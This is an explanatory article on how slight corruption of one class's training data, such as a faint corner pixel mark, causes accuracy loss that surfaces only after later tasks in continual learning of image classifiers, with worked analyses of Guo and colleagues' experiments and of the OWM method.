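# Delayed effects of training-data corruption: why the damage can stay hidden until later learning

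## What is delayed damage from training data, and how does it differ from ordinary forgetting?

Delayed damage is harm from faulty training data that is barely noticeable when a developer first tests a machine-learning model and becomes clear only after the model has learned something else. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture to a class. A neural network stores what it has learned in many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights step by step until the network's answers match the labels on the training examples. Later training changes the same weights again, so the effect of a bad batch of data can be quite different at the end of training than just after the network learned from it.

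Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits one at a time, from zero to nine. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection with about 6,000 training images of each digit. In one version of the experiment, they set a square of four pixels in the bottom right corner to a faint, easily overlooked grey in 90% of the training images of threes. They left the labels unchanged and tested the network only on threes without the mark. Immediately after learning threes, the network recognised nearly all of them. After it had learned the remaining six digits, it recognised about half, while a network trained without the marks had lost far less of its ability to recognise threes.

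The grey square is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. It is also an example of corruption. Here, corruption means any unwanted change to training data, accidental or deliberate, that produces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learns from and the data people test or use it on. Guo and colleagues point out that a slight defect in a sensor could leave a similar mark.

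### Learning one task after another

The digit network is a case of continual learning, the training of one model on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the earlier data. A task is one stage of training with its own data, such as one new digit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, put the aim formally. Tasks 1 to K arrive in order, and each task i has its own distribution of inputs and labels, D_i, and its own loss, L_i, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. After task k the model should keep the total expected loss over all the tasks so far,

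E_D1[L_1] + E_D2[L_2] + … + E_Dk[L_k],

as low as possible, although the developer can freely use only the data of task k. Large language models face a version of the same problem. Their developers train them on general text, then on instructions, then on human preferences or other rewards, and Hou and colleagues note that each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by learning later ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces its history. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild, because learning a new task makes many small weight changes whose effects on old tasks would mostly cancel out. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little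 training on new data wiped out much of the old learning. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples alternate, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the forgetting. The digit experiment is an especially hard case, known as class-incremental learning, because the network must eventually choose among all ten digits despite never having trained on threes and eights together.

*A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) divides methods against forgetting into three families. Regularisation methods restrict changes to weights thought important for earlier tasks, usually by adding a penalty to the loss. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. Parameter isolation gives each task its own part of the network, which prevents interference, but the network must often be told at test time which task an image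 belongs to. Hou and colleagues count methods that alter the direction of weight updates as a fourth family, whereas Guo and colleagues place one such method, adaptive orthogonal projection, under regularisation. All these methods try to preserve what the network learned from the earlier data, whether or not those data were sound.

### The accuracy matrix

To follow forgetting, a researcher has to test old tasks again after each new one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed collecting the results in a matrix. Write a(k,j) for the accuracy on task j, measured after the model has learned task k. Each row is then a moment in training, and each column follows one task through time. With three tasks and invented accuracies, in per cent, the matrix might look like this:

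| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 99 | – | – |
| After learning task 2 | 94 | 98 | – |
| After learning task 3 | 90 | 91 | 97 |

Papers most often quote the average of the last row, which is about 92.7% here. But as van de Ven and colleagues observe, a network that scores 0% on one task and 100% on another has the same average whether it forgot the old task or never learned the new one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore added a measure called backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the time the model learned it and the end. Here that is ((90 − 99) + (91 − 98)) / 2 = −8 points. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) measures forgetting from a slightly different baseline, the best accuracy the model ever reached on the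 task.

Neither measure can identify delayed damage, because both describe a single training run. A network that falls from 98% to 60% on the corrupted task might have fallen just as far with uncorrupted data.

### Measuring the delayed part

The remedy is a control run: the same sequence of tasks, with the same network and method, but with uncorrupted data. Let S be the corrupted task and K the last task in the sequence. The gap at time k is

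g(k) = a_control(k,S) − a_corrupted(k,S),

where both accuracies come from a clean test, a test on data that do not share the corruption. The gap right after the corrupted task, g(S), is the harm that was there from the start. The gap at the end is g(K). The delayed part of the damage is what later learning added:

g(K) − g(S).

Three invented cases show why the control run matters. The last three columns give differences in percentage points, and all other figures are accuracies on task S in per cent.

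| Case | Control, after S | Control, after K | Corrupted, after S | Corrupted, after K | g(S) | g(K) | Delayed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 88 | 95 | 55 | 3 | 33 | 30 |
| B | 98 | 60 | 95 | 57 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 98 | 88 | 68 | 58 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In cases A and B, the corrupted run starts at 95% and loses about 40 points, but corruption caused much of the loss only in case A. In case B, the control run also loses 38 points, so nearly all of the loss is ordinary forgetting. Case C ends about as badly as case A, at 58% compared with 55%, but a clean test on the first day would have revealed nearly all of the avoidable loss.

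Rearranging the terms gives another way to read the quantity:

g(K) − g(S) = [a_corrupted(S,S) − a_corrupted(K,S)] − [a_control(S,S) − a_control(K,S)].

The first bracket is the forgetting in the corrupted run, and the second is the forgetting in the control run. Delayed damage is therefore the forgetting beyond what the sequence of tasks would have caused anyway. In case A that is 40 − 10 = 30 points. Economists call this construction difference in differences and use it to separate the effect of a policy from a trend that would have occurred without it.

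The formula combines four measured accuracies, and each varies with the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If each has an independent standard error of one point, the delayed part has a standard error of two points, so an estimate of three points from a single pair of experiments would be weak evidence of delayed damage. Guo and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

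The difference is also harder to interpret when the control run itself forgets heavily, because the gap then has little room to grow. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. They applied standard image distortions, such as blur, to the training images of one task in a sequence drawn from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. When they distorted every class in the task and trained with elastic weight consolidation, a well-known regularisation method, the gap on that task shrank from 34.1 points to 10.3. The formula therefore gives a delayed part of about −24 points, even though the corrupted run did not recover. Its accuracy on the task fell from 48.2% to 25.6%, and the gap shrank only because the control run fell further, from 82.3% to 35.9%.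 A reader needs g(S) and g(K) separately, along with the control accuracies, before drawing much from the difference.

### Immediate harm, masked damage and drift

Immediate harm is a large g(S), which a clean test shows as soon as the model has learned the corrupted task. Much of what Pawlak and colleagues measured on the corrupted task is immediate harm. With a different regularisation method, learning without forgetting, the gap grew only slightly when they distorted every class in the task, from 14.5 points right after the model learned it to 16.2 at the end. When they distorted only half of the classes, the gap narrowed from 26.7 points to 17.4.

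A developer might still have missed that harm. People often set aside part of a new batch of data for testing, and if the batch is corrupt, the test data are too. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on such a validation set looked reasonable while accuracy on clean images was much worse. This is masked damage, which is present immediately but goes unseen because the test data share the corruption.

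An audio experiment shows how large masked damage can be. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a classifier to detect the sound of liquids. Every liquid clip in the training data also contained a woman speaking. They scored the classifier by averaging the share of liquid clips it detected and the share of other clips it correctly rejected, so a model that never predicted "liquid" would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.847 when the liquid clips in the test contained the same kind of speech, but 0.579 when they did not. A control model trained and tested on clips without the speech scored 0.829. The first classifier had evidently relied on the voice. Not every coincidence in the data has this effect. When the researchers paired dogs with ticking clocks, removing the clock made no significant difference.

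The general reason has long been known. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used simple pictures of stars and moons to show that a network can classify by a shape's position instead of the shape itself, and that no test drawn from the same source as the training data can distinguish the two rules. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about the common practice of splitting one dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, since the shortcut is equally present in both parts.

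A tester can expose masked damage by changing the test without training the model further, whereas delayed damage appears when the model learns something more and the test stays the same. It is easy to mistake one for the other if the test changes partway through. Suppose a model scores 96% after task S on images that carry the corruption, and 60% after task K on clean images. The drop looks like delayed damage, but the model might already have scored only 62% on clean images after task S. Guo and colleagues tested their network on unmarked threes both times, so its late failure cannot be masked damage that a better test uncovered.

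A model that passed its tests can also fail later because the world changes after deployment. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) covers this kind of drift, in which the data a model receives in use come to differ from its training data. In medicine, as *Validation is not enough* describes, hospitals change their workflows, record-keeping and software after they adopt a system, and a test on old records cannot anticipate those changes. Such decline seems to be common. Vela and colleagues, cited in *High Time for Pathology AI*, found it in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, though the figure is not an estimate for medical tools in particular. But drift can happen without any change to the model's weights, and rerunning the original test on an unchanged model will give the original score. Delayed damage requires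 further training, and it lowers the score on the original clean test.

The gap g(k) tracks only the corrupted task, column S of the accuracy matrix. Later sections cover two other outcomes. Corruption in one task can harm accuracy on other tasks, which a researcher can measure by applying the same subtraction between control and corrupted runs to those tasks' columns. It can also harm the network's plasticity, its ability to learn new tasks from its current state. For tasks after S, that harm would appear as lower values of a(k,k), the accuracy on task k just after the network learns it.

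## What happened when one class was trained on slightly altered images?

The experiment with threes is one of fourteen comparisons Guo and colleagues made between corrupted and control runs. They named the effect out-of-distribution forgetting in a paper posted in 2023 and revised in 2024. "Out-of-distribution" normally describes unusual inputs that differ from the training data. Here it describes ordinary, unmarked images, because the network learned the class mostly from marked ones.

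### Design

All fourteen comparisons used the same design as the experiment with threes. The network learned one class per task, only one class had the mark in its training images, and the test images were unmarked. The researchers ran every condition five times.

The images came from three collections. In MNIST, the corrupted class was the digit three, the fourth of ten tasks. In CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, it was automobiles, the second class. In CIFAR-100, it was the second of a hundred classes.

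The mark depended on the method being tested. On MNIST, only its brightness varied, at 32 out of 255 for regularisation methods and 64 for replay methods. On the photographs, the mark had full brightness and covered four pixels in 90% of the images for regularisation and parameter isolation methods, and one pixel in 50% of the images for replay methods.

Two of the eight methods restrict weight changes. Orthogonal weights modification (OWM) changes the weights only in directions orthogonal to the inputs of earlier tasks, so the network's responses to those inputs stay nearly the same. Adaptive orthogonal projection (AOP) is a refinement of OWM.

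Five methods use stored or generated examples:

- Experience replay (ER) keeps a random selection of earlier images and mixes them into later training.
- DER++ also stores the network's earlier outputs for those images and trains the network to reproduce them.
- iCaRL selects its stored images more carefully. It assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples have the nearest average in the network's internal representation.
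- Deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to produce imitations of old images.
- GDumb merely collects a balanced sample of images as the tasks arrive, and trains a network on that sample when a test is due.

The eighth method, CN-DPM, gives each task its own expert network and is a form of parameter isolation.

### Small gaps that grew

The table gives accuracies on unmarked images of the corrupted class, in per cent. The gaps g(S) and g(K) and the delayed part are in percentage points, and the delayed part is shown with its standard error. All differences are calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

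| Images | Method | Control, after S → end | Corrupted, after S → end | g(S) | g(K) | Delayed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | OWM | 99.5 → 89.3 | 92.9 → 51.9 | 6.7 | 37.4 | 30.7 ± 1.2 |
| MNIST | iCaRL | 99.8 → 84.6 | 98.7 → 59.6 | 1.1 | 25.1 | 24.0 ± 3.1 |
| MNIST | DGR | 99.1 → 83.4 | 94.6 → 67.4 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 11.5 ± 3.2 |
| MNIST | ER | 99.3 → 90.2 | 97.8 → 72.2 | 1.5 | 18.0 | 16.5 ± 2.8 |
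| CIFAR-10 | OWM | 94.4 → 52.6 | 91.3 → 33.8 | 3.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 ± 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOP | 98.8 → 60.1 | 91.9 → 27.7 | 6.9 | 32.4 | 25.5 ± 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | iCaRL | 95.5 → 68.9 | 92.7 → 55.1 | 2.8 | 13.8 | 11.0 ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ER | 95.4 → 54.8 | 95.1 → 46.8 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 7.7 ± 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GDumb | 96.4 → 74.4 | 93.2 → 66.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 5.2 ± 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DER++ | 97.3 → 85.2 | 96.8 → 80.8 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
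| CIFAR-10 | CN-DPM | 91.2 → 44.8 | 89.3 → 45.9 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −3.0 ± 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | iCaRL | 94.6 → 47.4 | 91.8 → 28.0 | 2.8 | 19.4 | 16.6 ± 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ER | 87.3 → 23.5 | 94.5 → 5.5 | −7.2 | 18.0 | 25.2 ± 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | GDumb | 96.2 → 11.4 | 94.0 → 7.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 ± 3.6 |

The standard errors are based on the assumption that the ± values Guo and colleagues print beside each accuracy are standard deviations across the five runs. Dividing a standard deviation by √5 then gives the standard error of the average. The delayed part combines four averages, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This calculation treats the early and late tests as independent, although they come from the same runs. Ignoring that dependence makes little difference in most rows, where the late accuracies vary far more than the early ones.

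The gap grew in thirteen of the fourteen rows. In eight of them, the delayed part is more than three times its standard error, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain it. With only five runs on each side, a difference must be about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. ER and DER++ on CIFAR-10 and iCaRL on CIFAR-100 are at or just below that threshold.

GDumb falls well short of it, and its results would be hard to interpret even if they were more precise. GDumb trains only when a test is due, so later tasks never overwrite anything it has learned. But they leave less room for the corrupted class in its balanced sample, and they add classes that the network can mistake for the corrupted one. A growing gap under GDumb would therefore have a different cause from a growing gap under OWM.

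Guo and colleagues emphasise the CN-DPM row as the exception and conclude that parameter-isolation methods escape the effect. The mark was as large and as frequent for CN-DPM as for OWM and AOP on the same photographs, so weaker corruption does not explain the result. However, the control run still lost 46 points. Separate experts protected the class from the mark's added effect, but the system recognised automobiles far less well at the end than at the start. The result also comes from only one method tested on one collection.

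Otherwise, the rows are poor evidence of which method is safest. DER++ has a much smaller delayed part than AOP, but only half of its images were marked, the marks were smaller, and the network was different. Guo and colleagues say they did not set out to rank the methods.

### How hidden was the damage at first?

In the paper's main example, OWM on MNIST, some of the damage was visible from the start. Right after the corrupted task, the network misclassified 7.2% of unmarked threes, compared with 0.5% in the control run. That gap of 6.7 points is roughly nineteen times its standard error. AOP on CIFAR-10 showed a similar gap, with error rates of 8.1% and 1.2%. Without a control run, a developer might well have accepted an accuracy of 92% or 93%. Comparing the two runs would have given a clear warning of the damage, but not of how severe it would become.

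iCaRL on MNIST is a better illustration of delayed damage. Its gap was 1.1 points at first and 25.1 at the end, and the later figure is about eight times its standard error. ER on CIFAR-10 had an even smaller initial gap, 0.3 points, but there the final gap of 8.0 has a standard error of 3.3 and is much less secure.

The oddest result came from ER on CIFAR-100. Immediately after the corrupted task, the corrupted run scored 7.2 points higher than the control run on unmarked images, but by the end it had nearly stopped recognising the class. There is no obvious reason why the mark should have helped, and the control runs varied widely at that stage, so the early advantage may be partly luck. If so, the estimate of 25.2 points for the delayed damage is too high, because it includes that advantage. The final gap of 18.0 points, with a standard error of 3.7, is the safer estimate.

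### The loss came in steps

In another version of the MNIST experiment, Guo and colleagues altered the threes with the fast gradient sign method instead of a corner mark. This method calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase a network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The researchers kept the other settings the same, including OWM as the learning method.

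Accuracy on unaltered threes fell from 94.3% to 22.8%, a larger drop than the corner mark caused. For this version the paper also gives the accuracy after each later digit:

| After learning | Control, % | Corrupted, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 98.6 | 88.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 92.4 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| 6 | 92.4 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| 7 | 92.1 | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| 8 | 90.0 | 24.8 | 65.2 |
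| 9 | 89.3 | 22.8 | 66.6 |

Accuracy fell unevenly. It dropped 38 points in the corrupted run and 6 in the control run when the models learned fives, then 13 and 2 points when they learned eights. Those two steps account for about 70% of the growth in the gap between the runs, which Guo and colleagues attribute to an overlap between the features of fives and eights and those of unaltered threes. A developer who tested again one task later, after the fours, would still have found 88.6% accuracy and might not have been concerned.

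The steps also mean the size of the effect probably depends on which classes come later. If the sequence had ended with fours, the experiment would have found a delayed effect of about 5 points instead of 61.

### How much corruption it took

Using OWM on MNIST, the researchers varied three properties of the corner mark, starting with its size, and measured the final accuracy on unmarked threes. Accuracy was 89.3% in the control run, 56.3% with one altered pixel out of 784, 51.9% with four, 44.6% with nine and 39.6% with sixteen. A single pixel therefore lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as sixteen did.

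Brightness had a similar effect. A mark with a brightness of 16, on a scale to 255, was enough to cause a substantial drop. In the 2024 revision, the researchers report 37.3% at a brightness of 64, twice the brightness used in the main OWM experiment.

Final accuracy stayed roughly level when the share of altered images in the class was low, and fell only when the share was high. So a few damaged pictures scattered through a class would probably do little, but a faulty sensor that recorded nearly every picture of the class could accidentally damage enough of them to lower accuracy.

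The MNIST results may also understate how much an image must be altered. The digits sit on a black background with an empty margin, so the bottom right corner is black in every unmarked image, and even a faint grey pixel there perfectly identifies a three. The CIFAR experiments used marks at full brightness, so they don't show whether a faint mark would work on photographs, where corners vary.

### Joint training and the other classes

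To test whether the order of learning mattered, Guo and colleagues also trained networks on all ten digits together, with the same marks on the same threes. These networks lost very little accuracy on unmarked threes, even with the mark in 90% of the images and at a brightness of 64. The marked images therefore caused the failure only when the network learned the other digits afterwards.

This comparison covers MNIST only, and it depends on the threes that were left unmarked. These make up ten per cent of the threes, or about 600 images, and a jointly trained network sees them alongside all the other digits. Pawlak and colleagues instead blurred every training image in two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving no clean examples of either, and trained on all the classes jointly. Accuracy on sharp images of those two classes was 0.1%, compared with 93.6% without the blur. When they blurred ten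 classes in CIFAR-100, the equivalent accuracy fell from 71.3% to 1.0%.

This kind of corruption can therefore damage joint training too. Guo and colleagues' narrower finding is that a minority of clean images can be enough to protect a class in joint training but not when the classes arrive one at a time.

The harm stayed almost entirely within the corrupted class. With OWM on MNIST, the other nine digits ended at nearly the same accuracy in both runs. Average accuracy on the uncorrupted classes also differed little for the other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, stronger corruption can harm other tasks, as a later section describes.

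### When the corrupted class came later

In the main experiments, the corrupted task was always near the start. For the 2024 revision, the researchers moved it to position 50 or 90 in the CIFAR-100 sequence, using iCaRL. The assumption about standard deviations allows a simple check of the final gaps. For two averages of five runs each, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is

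√((s₁² + s₂²) / 5).

At position 50 the control run ended at 31.8 ± 5.5% and the corrupted run at 28.4 ± 3.4%. The gap is 3.4 points, and its standard error is √((5.5² + 3.4²) / 5) = 2.9. The same calculation for all three positions gives:

| Position of corrupted task | Tasks still to come | g(S) | g(K) | Standard error of g(K) | Approximate 95% interval for g(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 2.8 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2 to 37 |
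| 50 | 50 | −0.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 | −3 to 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −3 to 9 |

The final gaps at positions 50 and 90 are within the noise. Their average is 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.9, which is still inconclusive. The intervals are also consistent with real damage of several points, so these runs do not show that late corruption is harmless.

The researchers concluded more firmly that corruption still adds to forgetting at the later positions, because the corrupted run lost a larger proportion of its initial accuracy. For position 50, the loss was about 40% in the control run and 46% in the corrupted run. For position 90, it was about 11% and 15%. But these figures come from the same few noisy runs, and expressing the losses as proportions does not make the difference more certain.

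If the ± values are already standard errors, the evidence is weaker still. The standard error at position 2 would be 16.6, so even the gap of 19.4 could easily be due to chance. The main MNIST result would still hold, because its final gap of 37.4 would have a standard error of only 2.5.

At least two things could explain a smaller effect late in the sequence. Fewer tasks remain to cause damage, and the network has less accuracy to lose, since even without corruption iCaRL recognised only 36.6% of the images in class 90 right after learning it.

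### What the experiments leave open

The fourteen comparisons are not independent confirmations because, apart from the change of position, they cover only one digit, one CIFAR-10 class and one CIFAR-100 class. Five runs with different random seeds measure how much the result varies for the same class, but not how much it would vary between classes. Much of the damage to threes came with fives and eights, so a digit that resembles fewer others might have suffered much less.

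The final test of each network is also harder than the earlier one. After the second task, a network has learned only two classes, so guessing would be right half the time. At the end it must choose among ten or a hundred. A network could have learned to recognize unmarked automobiles poorly from the start and still have distinguished them from the one other class. The control run's test gets harder too, but an easy test can hide part of the gap between the runs. Retesting the final network with only the classes it had learned by the end of task S as options would help separate confusion with later classes from a loss of what the network had learned about the old ones. If the gap shrank back, confusion would account for much of the damage, and loss for less of it.

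The final 51.9% accuracy on threes doesn't show whether the network lost what it had learned about them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a network can perform worse without losing the underlying knowledge, and that brief retraining on a few old examples sometimes restores its performance.

The experiments are also limited by their tiny images, networks that are small by current standards, and methods that date from 2017 to 2022. Guo and colleagues chose the strength and frequency of the marks to show that a slight shift can have this effect. They did not sample defects from real cameras or datasets, so their results can't be used to estimate how often accidental corruption would have the same effect.

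### Later work

No direct replication appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In the closest later experiment, by Pawlak and colleagues, the gaps on the corrupted CIFAR-100 task mostly shrank. Their results on other datasets were similar. When they blurred both classes of one CIFAR-10 task and trained with the Learning without Forgetting method, the gap was 10.9 points right after the task and 10.3 at the end. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, it fell from 32.3 to 24.0. These results show that a gap need not grow as training continues, but they do not refute those of Guo and colleagues, because blurring every image is a much heavier corruption than marking a corner.

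*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) also corrupts all the training images of a chosen task, for instance by rotating them or swapping their colours. The aim was to vary how similar the tasks were, not to test whether harm appears late.

The term "OOD forgetting" can mislead anyone looking for follow-up studies, because ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, use it for a network's declining ability to detect that an input belongs to none of the classes it has learned. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, which used no corrupted training data, accuracy on the first task stayed high while a standard score for detecting unfamiliar images dropped by 35 points.

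In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0 on sequences of simulated tasks with replay. Pi0 is a large pretrained model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. It forgot almost nothing under the original conditions. When the researchers changed the lighting, the camera angle or other details, its success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points after further training, depending on the set of tasks. The rate often dropped to almost zero after one or two more tasks.

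In both studies, replay preserved performance much better on images similar to the stored ones than on dissimilar images. But Ruiz and colleagues altered the test conditions and left the training data clean, so they had no corrupted run to compare with a control. Their result makes it more plausible that the pattern Guo and colleagues found also occurs in larger models, but it does not reproduce that pattern.

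## Why does later learning expose damage that was already there?

In Guo and colleagues' explanation of the late failures, the network learns to recognise a three partly by a mark and partly by its strokes, because most training images of threes carry the mark. The continual-learning method then protects the network's answers on those images, but this does not sufficiently protect its ability to recognise a three by its strokes alone. When the network later learns a digit with similar strokes, the weight changes weaken that ability. The network would probably still recognise a marked three, but the test images have no mark.

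Research outside continual learning supports the idea that a spurious feature can weaken a network's use of the real one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides shortcut learning into two processes, encoding the spurious feature and degrading the real one. In vision models, earlier layers typically contributed to the encoding and later layers to the degradation, though neither process was confined to a single layer. Continual learning also involves protecting old answers, and the rule behind OWM shows how that protection can fail.

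### What OWM protects

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, introduced OWM, the method behind Guo and colleagues' main digit experiment. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so a weight change that is orthogonal to an old input leaves the layer's response to that input the same. To restrict training to such changes, OWM collects the inputs of earlier tasks as the columns of a matrix A and computes

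P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If ordinary training would change the weights by ΔW_BP, OWM changes them by

ΔW = κ P ΔW_BP,

where κ is the learning rate. Multiplying by P removes nearly all of the change that would have affected the old inputs.

This protection covers the inputs in A and combinations of them. If the threes in A carry a mark, the protection may not cover unmarked threes.

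### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one output of a network scores how much an image looks like a three, and any score above 0.5 counts as a three. Each image has two numbers, one for the strength of the real feature, such as the strokes, and one for the strength of the mark. A marked three is (1, 0.8) and a clean three is (1, 0). The score is the sum of each number times its weight, and the target score for a three is 1.

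The network trains only on marked threes, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the weights along the direction (1, 0.8) until the score reaches 1, at weights (0.610, 0.488). A clean three now scores 0.610 and passes.

Next the network learns fives, which in this example share the real feature with threes but have no mark. To keep fives from being classified as threes, ordinary training would lower the first weight, a change in the direction (−1, 0). That would also lower the score of marked threes, so OWM removes the part of the change that would do this, leaving the direction (−0.390, +0.488). A step about half that long is (−0.2, +0.25), which is orthogonal to the marked input because 1 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.

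| | Weights | Score of a marked three | Score of a clean three |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning threes | (0.610, 0.488) | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| After learning fives | (0.410, 0.738) | 1.000 | 0.410 |

The network now fails on the clean three, even though the update followed OWM's rule exactly. The network also relies more on the mark than before, because the second weight had to grow to make up for the smaller first one.

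If the network had trained on clean threes, both the weights and the protected direction would have been (1, 0). OWM would then have blocked the whole change, and the clean score would have stayed at 1. The network would have had to use other features to distinguish fives from threes.

Guo and colleagues describe the loophole slightly differently. They assume that the method protects the features that clean and altered threes share, and that the network recognises clean threes mainly by features that altered threes lack. These assumptions fit the images they altered with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel, but fit the corner mark less well, because a marked three has all the strokes of an unmarked one. In the worked example the network loses the strokes anyway, because OWM protects the combined score rather than each feature's contribution.

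### Why the same change can cost more after corruption

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives a formula for forgetting that makes the asymmetry precise. It applies when a network's features stay fixed and only the final layer learns. If the network has fitted the old task perfectly and later learning changes its weights by Δ, the loss on the old task rises by

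½ ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ is the average of each old feature vector multiplied by its own transpose. The rise is zero only if the change avoids every feature direction that the old task uses. Störk checked the formula on 160 pairs of simulated tasks and found that it matched the measured forgetting almost to the last digit the computer could store. In deep networks whose features also change, this simple version predicts forgetting much less accurately.

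For the marked threes in the example, the formula gives zero. The clean threes need an extra term, because the network never fitted them perfectly. Störk also gives a version with that term, which holds for any kind of network under squared error. If r is the error before the change and d is the change in the score, the loss rises by rd + ½d². Here r is 0.610 − 1 = −0.390 and d is −0.2, so the rise is

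0.078 + 0.020 = 0.098.

If the clean three had started with a score of 1, the same change in score would have raised the loss by only 0.020. Because its score started lower, the change raised the loss by almost five times as much.

That shortfall barely affects accuracy, which depends only on whether each score is above the threshold. The clean three had already lost 0.39 of its score before training included any fives, but its score was still 0.11 above the threshold.

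A stronger mark reduces this margin and makes the clean score more vulnerable to the changes that OWM permits. If the mark has strength m, the clean score after training is 1 / (1 + m²). The last column of the table gives the smallest permitted change in the harmful direction that makes the clean three fail.

| Strength of the mark | Clean score after training | Margin above 0.5 | Smallest change that causes failure |
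|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.462 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.610 | 0.110 | 0.18 |

The change in the worked example has a length of 0.32, which is enough to cause failure with the strongest mark but not with the other two. This agrees with the finding that brighter marks did more damage on MNIST.

Real threes vary, so their scores don't all fall below the threshold at once. Suppose the scores of clean threes follow a bell curve centred on 0.610 with a standard deviation of 0.08. About 92% pass at first. If later learning lowers every score by 0.05, 77% still pass. A drop of 0.10 leaves 55% passing, and a drop of 0.20 leaves 13%. In a control run with scores centred on 1 and the same spread, practically every three would still pass after a drop of 0.20. The same drop in scores would therefore look like severe delayed damage in the first run and like no forgetting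 in the control.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in general terms in *Forgetting is Everywhere*. They argue that forgetting should be measured separately from success, because a learner can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance.

### The unmarked images in the real experiments

The worked example leaves out the unmarked threes, which made up 10% of the threes in the MNIST experiments and give the clean direction some protection. A real layer also has hundreds of inputs, and thousands of differently written threes together cover many directions, so the loophole is unlikely to be as simple as it is with two numbers.

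In the example, adding one clean three for every nine marked ones changes the weights that training eventually reaches. Only the weights (1, 0), which ignore the mark, now give every three a score of 1. But gradient descent approaches them slowly. It corrects the error mostly shared by marked and clean threes about 41 times as fast as the error that distinguishes them. The clean score quickly reaches about 0.64 and then rises slowly towards 1. If training stops early, much of the reliance on the mark remains.

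OWM's protection of the clean direction may also be weaker than one would expect from the number of clean images. Zeng and colleagues calculate P from the average input of each batch, a small group of images that the network processes together, rather than from every image. When nine images in ten carry the mark, every batch average looks like a mostly marked three, and the averages differ little from one another.

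Averaging can have a large effect. Suppose there are 6,000 threes in batches of 100. Averaging reduces the number of inputs from 6,000 to 60 and makes the share of marked images much more uniform across them. The information that would protect the difference between marked and clean threes becomes roughly 10,000 times weaker. With α set to 0.1, OWM would still allow about 81% of a change in that direction, compared with less than 0.1% if every image counted separately. These figures depend on the invented batch size and α, and Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. If correct, it would help to explain why 600 clean threes were enough in joint training but not under OWM.

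Replay methods probably have a related weakness, since their stored images come from the same corrupted data. If a memory holds 20 randomly chosen threes and 90% of the training threes are marked, it will contain two unmarked ones on average, and none about 12% of the time. The network can classify the marked images correctly by using the mark, so rehearsing them does less to preserve its ability to recognise the strokes.

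### What elastic weight consolidation protects

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to important weights but does not forbid them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add this penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

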